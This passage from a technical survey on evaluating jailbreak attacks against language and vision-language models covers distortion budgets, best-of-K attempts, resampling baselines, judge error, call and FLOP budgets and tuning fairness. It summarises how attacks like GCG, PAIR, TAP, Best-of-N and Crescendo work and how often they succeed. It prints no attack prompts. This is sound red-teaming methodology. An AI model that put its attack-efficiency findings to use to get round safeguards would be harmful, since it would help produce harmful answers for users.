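For some requests, a jailbreak method will fail at every budget tested. Statisticians call these results censored, because the smallest perturbation that works, if there is one, is known only to exceed the largest budget tested. Dropping these requests from the average can reverse a ranking of methods.

In the earlier ten-request example, the average minimum is 20.3/255 for attack A's seven successes and 22.3/255 for attack B's nine. A looks slightly better only because the calculation leaves out the three requests that A never breaks. If each unbroken request counted as 255/255, the averages would be 90.7/255 for A and 45.6/255 for B.

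Pintor and colleagues treat a failed search as needing an infinitely large perturbation, which avoids choosing an arbitrary number. They treat an image that the model already misclassifies as needing a perturbation of zero, and they report the median. Other percentiles work the same way. If a search stopped at 64/255 after breaking only 40% of requests, the median should appear as "above 64/255".

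Censoring is rarer with classifiers than with jailbreaks. An attack on a classifier with an unlimited budget can replace the whole image, so it should always succeed. Cinà and colleagues treat any failure as a sign that someone applied the attack incorrectly. A jailbreak may fail even with an unlimited budget, because the model may refuse a request whatever the image shows. The frontier may then never reach zero, which leaves T undefined in the optimality formula. Researchers would have to fix T in advance, for example at 64/255, and use it for every attack.

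### One image for many requests

A universal image has the same distortion for every request, so it has no separate minimum for each one. Its minimum has to be defined for a target ASR, for example as the smallest ε at which a single image jailbreaks the model on half of the requests.

The smallest perturbation that works can vary a lot with the target success rate. For the universal images that Kim and colleagues tested on LLaVA-1.5 and AdvBench, the minimum is at most 16/255 for a target of 50% and at most 64/255 for a target of 75%. No budget they tested reached 90%, so the result for that target is censored.

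A universal attack makes a different image at each budget, so the image made at 64/255 may fail on some requests where the 16/255 image succeeded. The attack's curve is therefore not a cumulative distribution of minima. However, bisection needs only eight searches in total, instead of eight for every request.

### What published jailbreaks measure

Four searches of the research literature found no jailbreak study that looks for the smallest perturbation that works for each request. The searches were not exhaustive, so such a study may exist.

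The closest result is from Carlini and colleagues, who reported average L2 distortions for four models. They started from random images, allowed arbitrarily large perturbations, and stopped each search at its first success or after 500 steps. They didn't then try to shrink the perturbations, so the figures are only upper bounds on the smallest distortion that works.

A related method, *Retention Score* (2024), estimates a vision-language model's jailbreak risk without running an attack, by scoring the model's responses to samples made with an image generator. It ran about 2 to 30 times faster than two existing attacks, but it doesn't produce an image that jailbreaks the model, so there is no distortion to measure. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) looks for the smallest ordinary change to an image, such as a loss of contrast, that a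 model can detect. That threshold doesn't show whether the model will answer a harmful request.

JaiLIP, the attack by Mia and Amini, looks the most like a minimum-norm method because they adapted it from Carlini and Wagner's penalty attack. However, it uses one value of the weight c for each model and one image for all prompts. It never checks whether the attack already works and would still work with less distortion. After 5,000 rounds, it returns the last image, even if an earlier one was better. To avoid this problem, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues keeps the best image from the whole search.

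The values of c also show how weakly JaiLIP can limit distortion. JaiLIP measures distortion as mean squared error, which is (16/255)², or about 0.004, if every colour value moves by 16/255. On BLIP-2, where c is 0.01, the search would allow that much distortion if it lowered the model's loss by 0.39. On MiniGPT-4, where c is 1.0, a drop of just 0.004 would be enough.

Mia and Amini report visual similarity scores for BLIP-2 but not MiniGPT-4, and no L2 or L∞ distances for either model. On MiniGPT-4, JaiLIP produced toxic answers to 66.4% of prompts, compared with 57.1% for the best version of projected gradient descent. Without distortion figures, we can't tell how much of that 9.3-point lead comes from larger changes to the image. In their test on 150 questions about transport, which used c = 1.0 for both models, the toxicity rate on BLIP-2 rose from 30.0% to 75.3%, but they report neither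 the distortion nor a result for projected gradient descent.

A researcher could turn JaiLIP into a minimum-norm method by setting a target ASR, trying a range of values for c, and keeping the least distorted image that reaches the target. In Mia and Amini's results on BLIP-2, projected gradient descent passed 60% at 16/255, so its minimum for that target is at most 16/255. JaiLIP also passed 60% with the single image they report, but a less distorted image might have done so too.

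## Giving every method the same number of attempts

Two attacks can share a perturbation budget (ε) and still have unequal chances, because one may get more attempts.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose every attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. Best-of-K success needs only one attempt to work:

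best-of-K success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%.

The formula covers one request, so to find the ASR for a whole set, a researcher must apply it to each request and average the results. Putting the average p into the formula instead can give a very different answer. The three invented attacks below all succeed on 10% of single attempts.

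| Success per attempt | Best of 1 | Best of 5 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every request | 10% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 20% on half the requests, 0% on the rest | 10% | 34% | 50% |
| 100% on a tenth of the requests, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Rankings can therefore reverse as the number of attempts, K, grows. With one attempt, an attack that always breaks the same 30% of requests and never breaks the rest is 25 points ahead of an attack that succeeds 5% of the time on every request. The second attack overtakes the first at seven attempts, and by 50 it has broken 92% of requests, compared with 30% for the first.

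The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. An attack that rewrites its prompt based on each refusal may do better on later attempts, so researchers have to measure its success at each K directly.

### 392 answers compared with one

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of success rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities behind the two rates are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate measures its quantity accurately. Comparing a best-of-392 rate with a one-attempt rate fails conceptual coherence, even with a perfect judge and an unlimited supply of requests.

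Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat. Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG, the gradient-based text attack. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks each word. It drew eight answers with each of 49 combinations of settings, for a total of 392 answers per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising answer for the judge. GCG ran for 500 search steps but gave the judge only one answer, drawn with the final prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would take 392 of the prompts GCG produced during its search and count a request as broken if any of them worked.

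They then tested how much of the success came from the settings and how much from the number of attempts. Using the same 100 requests, they drew 49 answers at every combination of settings, including higher temperatures than in the original study. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. One-attempt ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while best-of-49 ASR climbed as the temperature rose.

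The results for individual requests explain the difference. A higher temperature made success less likely on many requests, but it also raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancel out in the average for one attempt, but not over 49 attempts. Raising a request's chance of success per attempt from 0 to 2% raises its best-of-49 success from 0 to 63%, while lowering another's from 90% to 70% has almost no effect on its best-of-49 success.

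### Plain resampling as a baseline

A researcher who reports best-of-K success should show that the attack beats sending the unaltered request K times. Chouldechova and colleagues ran this baseline on 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues that compared 17 jailbreaks. That study gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts but sent each unaltered request only once, and the baseline success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat was 0.31. With 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0, the baseline rose to 0.83.

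The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most had scored below 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. But much of the jailbreaks' apparent advantage over the 0.31 baseline could come from extra attempts.

The 0.83 probably overstates the danger, because many of the requests were mild. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one request, among the ten about political activities, where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy.

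Judge errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of 50 harmless answers 39% of the time. The earlier formula for judge error on a single answer therefore understates the error when K is large.

### Best-of-N sampling

A stronger baseline makes a small random change to the input before each attempt. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* on text, images and audio with 159 harmful requests. They changed capitalisation and scrambled characters in text, varied the font, colour and position of requests written in images, and varied audio features such as speed, pitch and background noise. The method needs no gradients and doesn't learn from earlier failures.

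With 10,000 attempts per request, the text version succeeded on 89% of requests on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a single unaltered request succeeded only 0.6% of the time. With 7,200 attempts, the image version succeeded on 25% to 88% of requests across six models, and the audio version on 59% to 87% across four models. On GPT-4o, text reached 87% and images 56% with the same 7,200 attempts, so the difference isn't due to the number of attempts.

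Success rose with the number of attempts N in a fairly regular way, which Hughes and colleagues fitted with a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted separately for each model and type of input. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text attack succeeded on 41% of requests with 100 attempts and 78% with 10,000. A power law through those two points gives about 62% at 1,000, so the first tenfold increase adds 21 percentage points and the second adds 16. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted final success rates with an average error of 4.6 points, although they tended to underestimate the highest rates.

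Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the relationship isn't a true power law because the exponent drifts as N grows. Biroli's model instead starts from differences between requests and between variations of the same request. When fitted on up to 100 variations, it predicted results at 10,000 for open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the words rather than to the text. The power law and Biroli's curve can diverge outside the range that either study tested, so an extrapolated success rate is a poor basis for ranking attacks.

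Hughes and colleagues also compared Best-of-N with plain resampling, giving each 500 attempts. On text, the random variations multiplied the success rate by 3.5 on two models and by 22 on a third. On images, plain resampling never jailbroke Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The size of the image attack's advantage is unclear, because the paper reports a 56% success rate on that model with 500 attempts in one place and 33% with 7,200 in another. More attempts can't lower the success rate, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different set-up.

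Plain resampling was much weaker here than in the test on Llama 2 7B. Hughes and colleagues used a temperature of 1, different models and different requests, and any of these could explain the gap. Researchers should therefore compare a new attack with both baselines, tuning the temperature for each.

### Prompts that work only once

Best-of-K success shows whether an attacker can get one harmful answer. It doesn't show whether the prompt that produced it will work again. Hughes and colleagues sent their successful inputs to the same models another 100 times. At a temperature of 1, the inputs produced harmful answers on average 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio, so many of the original successes were partly luck.

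A low repeat rate hardly matters to someone who wants one set of instructions, because they can stop after the first success. It matters more to someone who plans to publish a prompt or post an image for other people's assistants to read. If an input works 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%, but the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.0006% (0.3^10). A paper can report both best-of-K success and the repeat rate of the winning inputs.

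An unstable judge can also make a successful attack look unrepeatable. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four text attacks on five open models, using two versions of the classifier Llama Guard 3 as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from randomness in the judge. Raising the temperature to 1.0 cut the ten-verdict ASR of one attack, Crescendo, from 86% to 32%.

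The attacks kept the same order under the stricter rule, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. However, some of the tests used only ten requests, so one changed verdict could move the ASR by ten percentage points. A judge run at temperature 0 gives consistent verdicts, but it can still make the same mistake every time.

Monteuuis and colleagues also tried accepting a prompt during the search only after it had produced ten harmful verdicts in a row. This raised the later ten-verdict ASR by 12 to 30 points compared with accepting it after one. Each check sends the prompt to the target again, so a fair comparison has to count those checks toward the attack's total attempts.

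### Shared limits on target calls

In *Fair ASR*, He and colleagues compared 11 text attacks, giving each the same limit on calls to the target model. Refusals, blocked answers and warm-up answers all counted towards the limit, and a request that returned five separately sampled answers counted as five calls. They chose calls as the unit because every black-box attack makes them and outsiders can count them. Commercial services also limit how often people can query a model, and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests.

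TAP and Best-of-N are the two attacks that swapped places in the earlier example from this study. TAP uses a helper model to write and prune a branching set of candidate prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, it led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% with five target calls but trailed by 91.5% to 96.0% with 100, because Best-of-N gained more from the extra attempts.

The same reversal appears on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests. The table gives average success across five target models for five of the attacks.

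| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM ranks first at every call limit, but the order of the others changes with the limit. PAIR is last of the five at one call, third at five calls and last again at 30. He and colleagues repeatedly resampled the requests to check whether such curves were stable on two models. The overall patterns persisted, although some attacks' margins of error overlapped at individual limits. These margins don't include the variation from rerunning an attack or changing the judge.

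ReNeLLM's lead also depends on work that a count of target calls leaves out. The method may rewrite a prompt several times before sending it to the target. To reach 60% success on Llama-3.1-8B, it needed one target call per request but an average of 17.5 calls to its helper model. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but averaged 7.1 helper calls. He et al. report the two counts separately because there is no general rate for converting one into the other. Neither count includes calls to the filter that checks ReNeLLM's rewritten prompts.

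Best-of-N did much worse on newer commercial models. With 20 target calls, it succeeded on 7% of requests to GPT-5, 2% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. TAP averaged 35% across the three. Best-of-N is still worth running as a baseline, but beating it with few calls on a well-defended model is weak evidence that a new attack is good.

Counting calls can also hide differences in their length. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a prefix of 100 example exchanges, which cut the attempts needed for 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6,000 to 274, but each attempt required the model to process far more text. *Fair ASR* acknowledges that its budget doesn't cover text length, price or the human work of writing templates.

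### Conversations, retries and restarts

Attempts are harder to count when an attack takes place over a conversation. The attacker may send several messages, retry one after a refusal, or abandon the conversation and start again. Counting all of that as one attempt would leave most of the calls to the target model uncounted.

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five attacks of this kind on 159 harmful requests. They first used each attack's original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target per request. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Separately, they replaced each attack's own judge with a rule that three judges had to agree. The table shows the results on GPT-4o.

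| Attack | Original settings, own judge | Limited exchanges, own judge | Limited exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Crescendo moves from fourth place to first. ActorBreaker loses 34 points when it has fewer exchanges, probably because it can no longer restart with a different approach. The tighter limit lowers Foot-In-The-Door's score by only 7.5 points, but the stricter judging rule lowers it by another 61.7. If only the number of attempts had been matched, Foot-In-The-Door would have tied for second.

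Crescendo's score rose by five points under the tighter limit, but this doesn't mean that fewer exchanges help. The original settings differ in more than the number of exchanges, and a change that small is within the range of chance for 159 requests. Crescendo also did not rank first on every model. On GPT-5, XTeaming led it by 25.2% to 18.3% with both controls in place.

*MT-JailBench* also tested whether an attack needs a varied list of planned strategies. It compared Crescendo's prompt generator, run repeatedly with one fixed strategy and some randomness, with XTeaming's generator, which used a different planned strategy on each run. Both used the same rules for retrying and restarting. They eventually reached similar success rates, and Crescendo's generator needed fewer runs. Repeating a simple method is therefore a useful baseline for conversations as well as for single prompts.

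### Recording and scoring attempts

Researchers should log every attempt, including failures. Each entry should include the input, the answer, the sampling settings, the judges' verdicts and the attempt's place in the sequence. With such a log, readers can calculate success at other values of K or apply another judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs lacked the detail needed to answer their questions.

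Papers should plot the ASR at every K up to the limit, just as they should plot it at every ε. For methods whose attempts are independent, one long run is enough. If c of n logged attempts succeeded on a request, the chance that a random selection of K attempts contains at least one success is:

1 − (ways to choose K of the n − c failures) / (ways to choose K of all n attempts)

If 3 of 100 attempts at a request succeed, the best-of-10 success rate is 27%, which is the chance that 10 attempts drawn at random from the 100 include at least one success. The researcher calculates this rate for each request and averages the results. The calculation doesn't work for attacks such as PAIR and TAP, whose later prompts depend on earlier answers, so their logs have to stay in the original order.

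The calculation also needs runs that continue after the first success. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts and each run stops as soon as it works. A run that ends at attempt 20 contains one success in 20, which suggests a rate of 5%. Averaging these rates over many runs would give an estimated one-attempt success rate of 4.7% instead of 1%. Hughes and colleagues describe drawing random samples from runs that stop at the first success, so their curves may be too high at small N. Their success rates at the full number of attempts don't have this problem.

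Early stopping can also make the final success rate too low. When Hughes and colleagues reviewed the flagged answers by hand, they rejected some that the automatic judge had accepted. Those runs had already ended, so the attack never used its remaining attempts. The researchers say this explains why success seemed to level off on some models.

Every answer should count towards the limit, including those from retries, restarts and checks of a successful prompt. If an attack makes 100 variations of a prompt and samples three answers to each, it has used 300 target calls. A paper should also report how it combined the attempts. Suppose an attacker makes two universal images, and each breaks a different half of the requests. The better single image has an ASR of 50%, but trying both on every request gives 100%. Both figures are legitimate, but the second needs two target calls per request.

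The judge that helps an attack choose its best answer should be separate from the judge that scores the result. Suppose an attack never works, but a judge wrongly accepts 2% of its answers. With 50 attempts per request, it will accept at least one answer on 64% of requests. If the same judge also does the scoring, the measured ASR is 64%. If a second judge with the same error rate and independent errors scores only the chosen answer, the measured ASR falls to about 1.3%.

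Two judges often share mistakes, especially if developers trained them in similar ways. Huang and colleagues chose answers with a separate scoring model, but they trained it in the same way as their final judge, on different data from the same source. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using the final judge to choose answers as well raised the ASR only modestly. We can't tell from that result whether both models were accurate or whether they made the same mistakes. *Fair ASR* uses one judge both to stop each attack and to score it, so false positives can build up over its 100 calls. A blind check by human labellers would show how much this affects the ranking.

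Matching target calls doesn't equalise the gradient searches or other work behind each answer, so computation needs a separate limit.

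## Giving every method the same computation

Counting FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs, puts target calls, gradient searches and an attack's other work on one scale.

### How to count FLOPs

A forward pass is one run of a model from its input to its output. It costs approximately:

FLOPs per forward pass = 2 × parameters × tokens

The factor of 2 comes from the multiplication and addition that each parameter requires per token, about one of each. A model with 7 billion parameters that processes 700 tokens therefore uses about 9.8 × 10^12 FLOPs, or 9.8 TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs).

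An attack that uses gradients also needs backward passes, which work back from the output to the input. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual estimate that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. That estimate comes from training, where half of the backward pass computes how to change the model's weights. An image attack doesn't change the weights, so if its code skips that half, a backward pass takes about as much computation as a forward pass. Counting it as two forward passes instead of one raises the attack's total by 50%, so researchers should report which figure they use.

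The total also has to include any helper model that writes prompts, and the judge if the attack uses its verdicts to decide when to stop. A judge that only scores the finished results is left out because it is part of the experiment, not the attack.

FLOP counts for generated text also depend on an assumption about caching. A model writes an answer one token at a time, and most software stores the earlier calculations so that it processes each token only once. For a 100-token prompt and a 300-token answer, that means processing about 400 tokens. Without the stored calculations, the model would reprocess all the preceding text for each new token, or about 75,000 tokens in total. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, which compares text attacks, gives some of its FLOP counts without this saving, so they aren't directly comparable to counts that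 include it.

### Risk-compute curves

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three text attacks on ten models, with up to ten steps per request. At the end of each step, the target model answered once and a judge model with 8 billion parameters evaluated the answer.

- The template attack, JailBroken, puts the request into one of eight ready-made formats, chosen at random. It pays only for the target and the judge.
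- The rewriting attack, PAIR, also pays for a helper model with 7 billion parameters.
- The gradient attack, GCG, calculates one gradient per step and then tests 128 candidate strings. The researchers charge the gradient as three forward passes, so each step costs 131 forward passes before the target answers.

They plotted a "risk-compute curve", which shows the share of requests broken against the average FLOPs used per request at each number of steps. A run's compute is counted only up to its first success, or for every step if it never succeeds. They also report the compute to 50% risk, which is the average used per request at the smallest number of steps that breaks half the requests. This is infinite if an attack never breaks half.

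The table gives their results for Tulu3-8B-DPO, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 200 requests from HarmBench.

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk | ASR after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (GCG) | 521 TFLOPs | 52% |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 80 TFLOPs | 75% |
| Template (JailBroken) | 41 TFLOPs | 67% |

After ten steps, the rewriting attack leads the template attack by eight points. But the template attack reaches 50% with about half the computation. The order by computation was the same on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench, where the two attacks almost tied on ASR, at 74% and 73%. (Some requests appear in both sets, so the second result isn't fully independent.)

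These figures don't show which attack would perform better with equal computation. The template attack stopped at ten steps, when it had probably used less computation than the rewriting attack. A compute-matched test would let it continue until both had used the same amount.

The gradient attack needed almost 13 times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50%. However, ten steps is a very short run for GCG, which ran for 500 in the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. GCG starts from a string of 20 exclamation marks and replaces one token per step, so ten steps can change at most half of them. The 52% therefore doesn't reliably indicate what a full search would achieve, though a full search would take about 50 times as much computation.

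A full comparison would include plain resampling with the same computation. On the base version of the same model, before any training to follow instructions, the template attack passed 50% after 9.2 TFLOPs, so one attempt can't have used more than that on average. At that rate, 521 TFLOPs would be enough for more than 50 attempts. Some of the gradient attack's success may come from drawing up to ten answers, and without a resampling baseline we can't tell how much.

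The 9.2 TFLOPs also conflict with another figure in the paper. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the judge's input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per step, but a judge of that size would need about 29 TFLOPs to read 1,800 tokens. The lengths may be in characters rather than tokens. If instead the totals leave out some of the judge's computation, the gap between the template and gradient attacks is smaller than it looks, because the judge accounts for a much larger share of the template attack's computation.

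### Comparing computation across models

An attack's FLOP total depends on the model's size as well as its resistance. Between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the gradient attack's compute to 50% risk rose from 20 to 400 TFLOPs. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 14 times as much compute, which accounts for most of the 20-fold rise. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models resist this attack better. The drop in ten-step ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence of this than the rise in FLOPs.

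The template attack's compute rose only 2.8-fold between the same models, from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. Much of that compute is used to run the judge, which stayed the same size.

Risk-compute curves can also cross, as success-versus-distortion curves do. Under the rewriting attack, Qwen3-4B was harder to break than a version with extra safety training when the attacker had little computation, but easier to break when the attacker had more. The compute needed also depends on the type of request. On the version with extra safety training, the template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk in the hardest category of harm as in the easiest. Methods should therefore face the same requests as well as the same limit on FLOPs.

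### Spreading the cost of a universal image

Whether a universal image is cheap depends on how many requests share the cost of its search.

Suppose a vision-language model has 7 billion parameters, and the image, the request and an example answer come to 700 tokens. The search tests the image on eight example answers at each of 5,000 steps:

forward passes: 2 × 7 billion × 700 × 8 × 5,000 = 3.9 × 10^17 FLOPs

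If the search calculates gradients only for the image, the backward passes take as much computation as the forward passes, for a total of 7.8 × 10^17. If each backward pass takes twice as much as a forward pass, the total is 1.2 × 10^18.

Suppose a rewriting attack runs for 20 rounds on each request. Its helper, target and judge also have 7 billion parameters each, and together they process 1,500 tokens per round. That comes to 2.1 × 10^13 FLOPs per round, or 4.2 × 10^14 per request. The table shows the image search's FLOPs divided by the number of requests.

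| Requests | Universal image, FLOPs per request | Rewriting attack, FLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 × 10^17 | 4.2 × 10^14 |
| 100 | 7.8 × 10^15 | 4.2 × 10^14 |
| 1,900 | 4.1 × 10^14 | 4.2 × 10^14 |
| 10,000 | 7.8 × 10^13 | 4.2 × 10^14 |

The two attacks break even at about 1,900 requests, or 2,800 if the backward pass costs double. With 100 requests, the image costs about 19 times as much per request. With 10,000, it costs less than a fifth as much. (Sending the finished image with each request adds a little. If the target processes 1,000 tokens each time, the break-even point rises by about 3%.)

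If the rewriting attack stops at its first success and averages eight rounds, it uses 1.7 × 10^14 FLOPs per request, and the break-even point rises to about 4,700 requests. If the image succeeds on 90% of requests and the rewriting attack on 45%, comparing FLOPs per success halves the original break-even point to about 930 requests.

Benchmarks usually have a few hundred requests at most, so dividing the computation used to make a universal image by the number of requests gives a high figure per request. That figure is reasonable for an attacker who wants answers to a few questions. If the attacker will post the image for thousands of people to use, the computation per request is close to zero. Both cases can be covered by reporting the computation for preparation separately from the computation for each use, and giving the break-even point.

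A per-request image has no such saving. Even if its search used one example answer per step instead of eight, it would take 9.8 × 10^16 FLOPs per request, more than 200 times as many as the rewriting attack.

### Equal steps and equal calls

Two attacks can run for the same number of steps and still use different amounts of computation. The text attack that Qi and colleagues ran in 2023 needed roughly 12 times as much computation as their image attack, even though both ran for 5,000 steps and used eight example sentences at a time. The extra computation came from trying replacement words.

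The researchers could have matched the computation by stopping the text attack after about 420 steps or giving the image attack 60,000. The text attack lost despite its extra computation, so the mismatch doesn't undermine their result. If it had won by a few points, it would have been unclear whether the method or the extra computation was responsible. Equal steps are a fair limit only when each step takes the same amount of computation, as with two versions of projected gradient descent that use the same model and the same number of examples per step.

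The same number of target calls can also require different amounts of computation. Biroli treats the success of repeated sampling as a function of the number of variations of a prompt and the number of answers drawn from each. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens and each answer has 200. Drawing one answer from each of 100 variations makes the model process 220,000 tokens. Drawing five answers from each of 20 variations also takes 100 calls, but the model processes only 60,000 tokens if the software stores its work on each prompt and reuses it. Biroli finds that the best split depends on whether new variations or extra answers take less computation, so a paper should report the number of variations and the number of answers per variation, not just their product.

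### Equal tuning

Researchers often try many settings for their own attack and run older attacks with the settings in their original code. Suppose chance alone gives an attack's measured ASR a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Even if the settings made no difference, the best of 20 trials would score about 7 points higher, on average, than a single trial.

A researcher can give every method the same tuning budget, choose the settings on a separate set of requests, and run the final test once with new random choices. The budget can be a number of trials, which suits a test of how well each method can perform, or a total number of FLOPs, which suits a test of what an attacker with limited hardware could do. With equal FLOPs, a method that uses a lot of compute per trial may get only one or two trials. The researcher should report how many settings they tried for each method and how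 much compute the trials used.

The same applies to the work of adapting an attack to a new limit, such as the fluency filter used by Boreiko and colleagues. They also changed the stopping rule for the BEAST attack, which originally ran for one minute per request. A time limit allows more computation on a faster processor, so they let BEAST run for more FLOPs instead.

### Objections to counting FLOPs

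Developers of commercial models rarely publish how many parameters they have, so outsiders can't calculate the FLOPs behind each answer. He and colleagues give this as one reason for limiting target calls instead. But a comparison on a single target doesn't always need the exact size. Suppose attack A makes the target process 2,000 tokens per request. Attack B uses only 500 target tokens, plus 20,000 tokens from a helper with 8 billion parameters. The two cost the same when:

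target's parameters × (2,000 − 500) = 8 billion × 20,000

This gives about 107 billion parameters. A needs less computation than B on a smaller target and more on a larger one, so the researcher can report this threshold without specifying the target's size. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count toward its size here.

Tokens are another option, since commercial services usually report them, and *Jailbreak Foundry* plots attack success against them. However, a token from a small helper model takes much less computation than one from a large target, and a token count leaves out gradient calculations. The plot works for that benchmark's attacks because they all use text and none needs the target's weights. It couldn't fairly include an image attack that spends most of its computation on gradients.

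A transfer attack does most of its computation on a model whose size is known, but the paper still has to identify that model. Ehghaghi and colleagues also prepared attack strings on one model and used them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests. The paper names the first model as Tulu3-8B-DPO in one passage and as the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 in others. Each search step would take about 16 times as much computation on Tulu3-8B-DPO as on the Qwen2.5 model.

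He and colleagues also object that a single total combines resources that have different practical limits. An attacker can run a gradient search privately for a week, but a commercial service may suspend an account after a few harmful requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues reply that FLOPs don't depend on the hardware, and that anyone can convert them into energy, time or money. But the conversion isn't the same for every attack. A processor can test GCG's 128 candidates at the same time, while a rewriting attack has to wait for each refusal before writing its next prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs may not reflect delays, memory or how well work runs in parallel.

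Reporting several totals avoids most of this problem. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports the number of answers drawn from the target, the FLOPs, and the seconds on a named graphics processor for each successful attack. But its averages cover only successful runs, which can leave out most of the computation. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20 of 100 requests, using 10 TFLOPs on each, and uses 50 TFLOPs on each of the 80 failures. The average successful run uses 10 TFLOPs, but all 100 runs together use 4,200 TFLOPs, or 210 per success.

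The template attack's 41 TFLOPs cover only the target and the judge, not the work people did to invent and test the eight formats, while the gradient attack's 521 TFLOPs include its whole search. This comparison is fair for an attacker who finds the formats online, but not for testing which method discovers jailbreaks more efficiently, because it counts discovery only for the gradient attack. FLOPs can't measure human work, so the paper should report it separately, in hours if anyone recorded them. It should also report the work of programming each attack separately. *Jailbreak Foundry* used an average of 3.9 million tokens per attack to turn published papers into working code, and its plot of the resources each attack uses when run leaves those tokens out.

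### Combining distortion and computation

An image attack's success depends on both the perturbation budget (ε) and the computation, so a full comparison measures success at several values of each. One long search at each ε can cover many levels of computation if the researcher saves the image at several points, for example after 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 steps, and tests every saved image. This doesn't work if the step sizes depend on the total number of steps, because an image saved halfway through the search then differs from the one a shorter search would have produced.

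The table shows invented results for two attacks. The columns give the total computation for the whole request set.

| Attack | ε | 10^16 FLOPs | 10^17 FLOPs | 10^18 FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/255 | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| A | 16/255 | 15% | 40% | 60% |
| A | 32/255 | 30% | 55% | 65% |
| B | 8/255 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| B | 16/255 | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| B | 32/255 | 50% | 55% | 55% |

At every ε, B leads with 10^16 FLOPs and A leads with 10^18. A test at only one level of computation would give the same ranking at all three values of ε but miss the reversal.

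The clearest plot is usually a row of panels, one for each level of computation, with ε on the horizontal axis and both attacks in every panel. With many levels, a coloured grid of A's ASR minus B's is easier to read. Computation needs a logarithmic scale because it can vary a thousandfold. If the axis shows FLOPs per request, the caption has to include the number of requests, because a universal image needs fewer FLOPs per request as that number grows.

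Repeated searches matter here too, because the ASR can vary widely from one saved image to the next, as it did for Kim and colleagues. A single search at each ε would make the grid very noisy.

Boreiko and colleagues come closest to this design for text. They plot each attack's success against its total FLOPs under their fluency limit, and the random-search attack PRS did best on both measures. The lines in the plot end at different amounts of computation because the attacks have different stopping rules, so a short line doesn't show that more computation would have been useless.

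In a smaller test, they ran PRS on Llama2-7b with 50 requests under different filters.

| Filter | ASR | Median FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10^16 |
| Table of word-pair frequencies | 62% | 5.2 × 10^16 |
| Perplexity measured by Llama2-7b itself | 62% | 2.3 × 10^17 |

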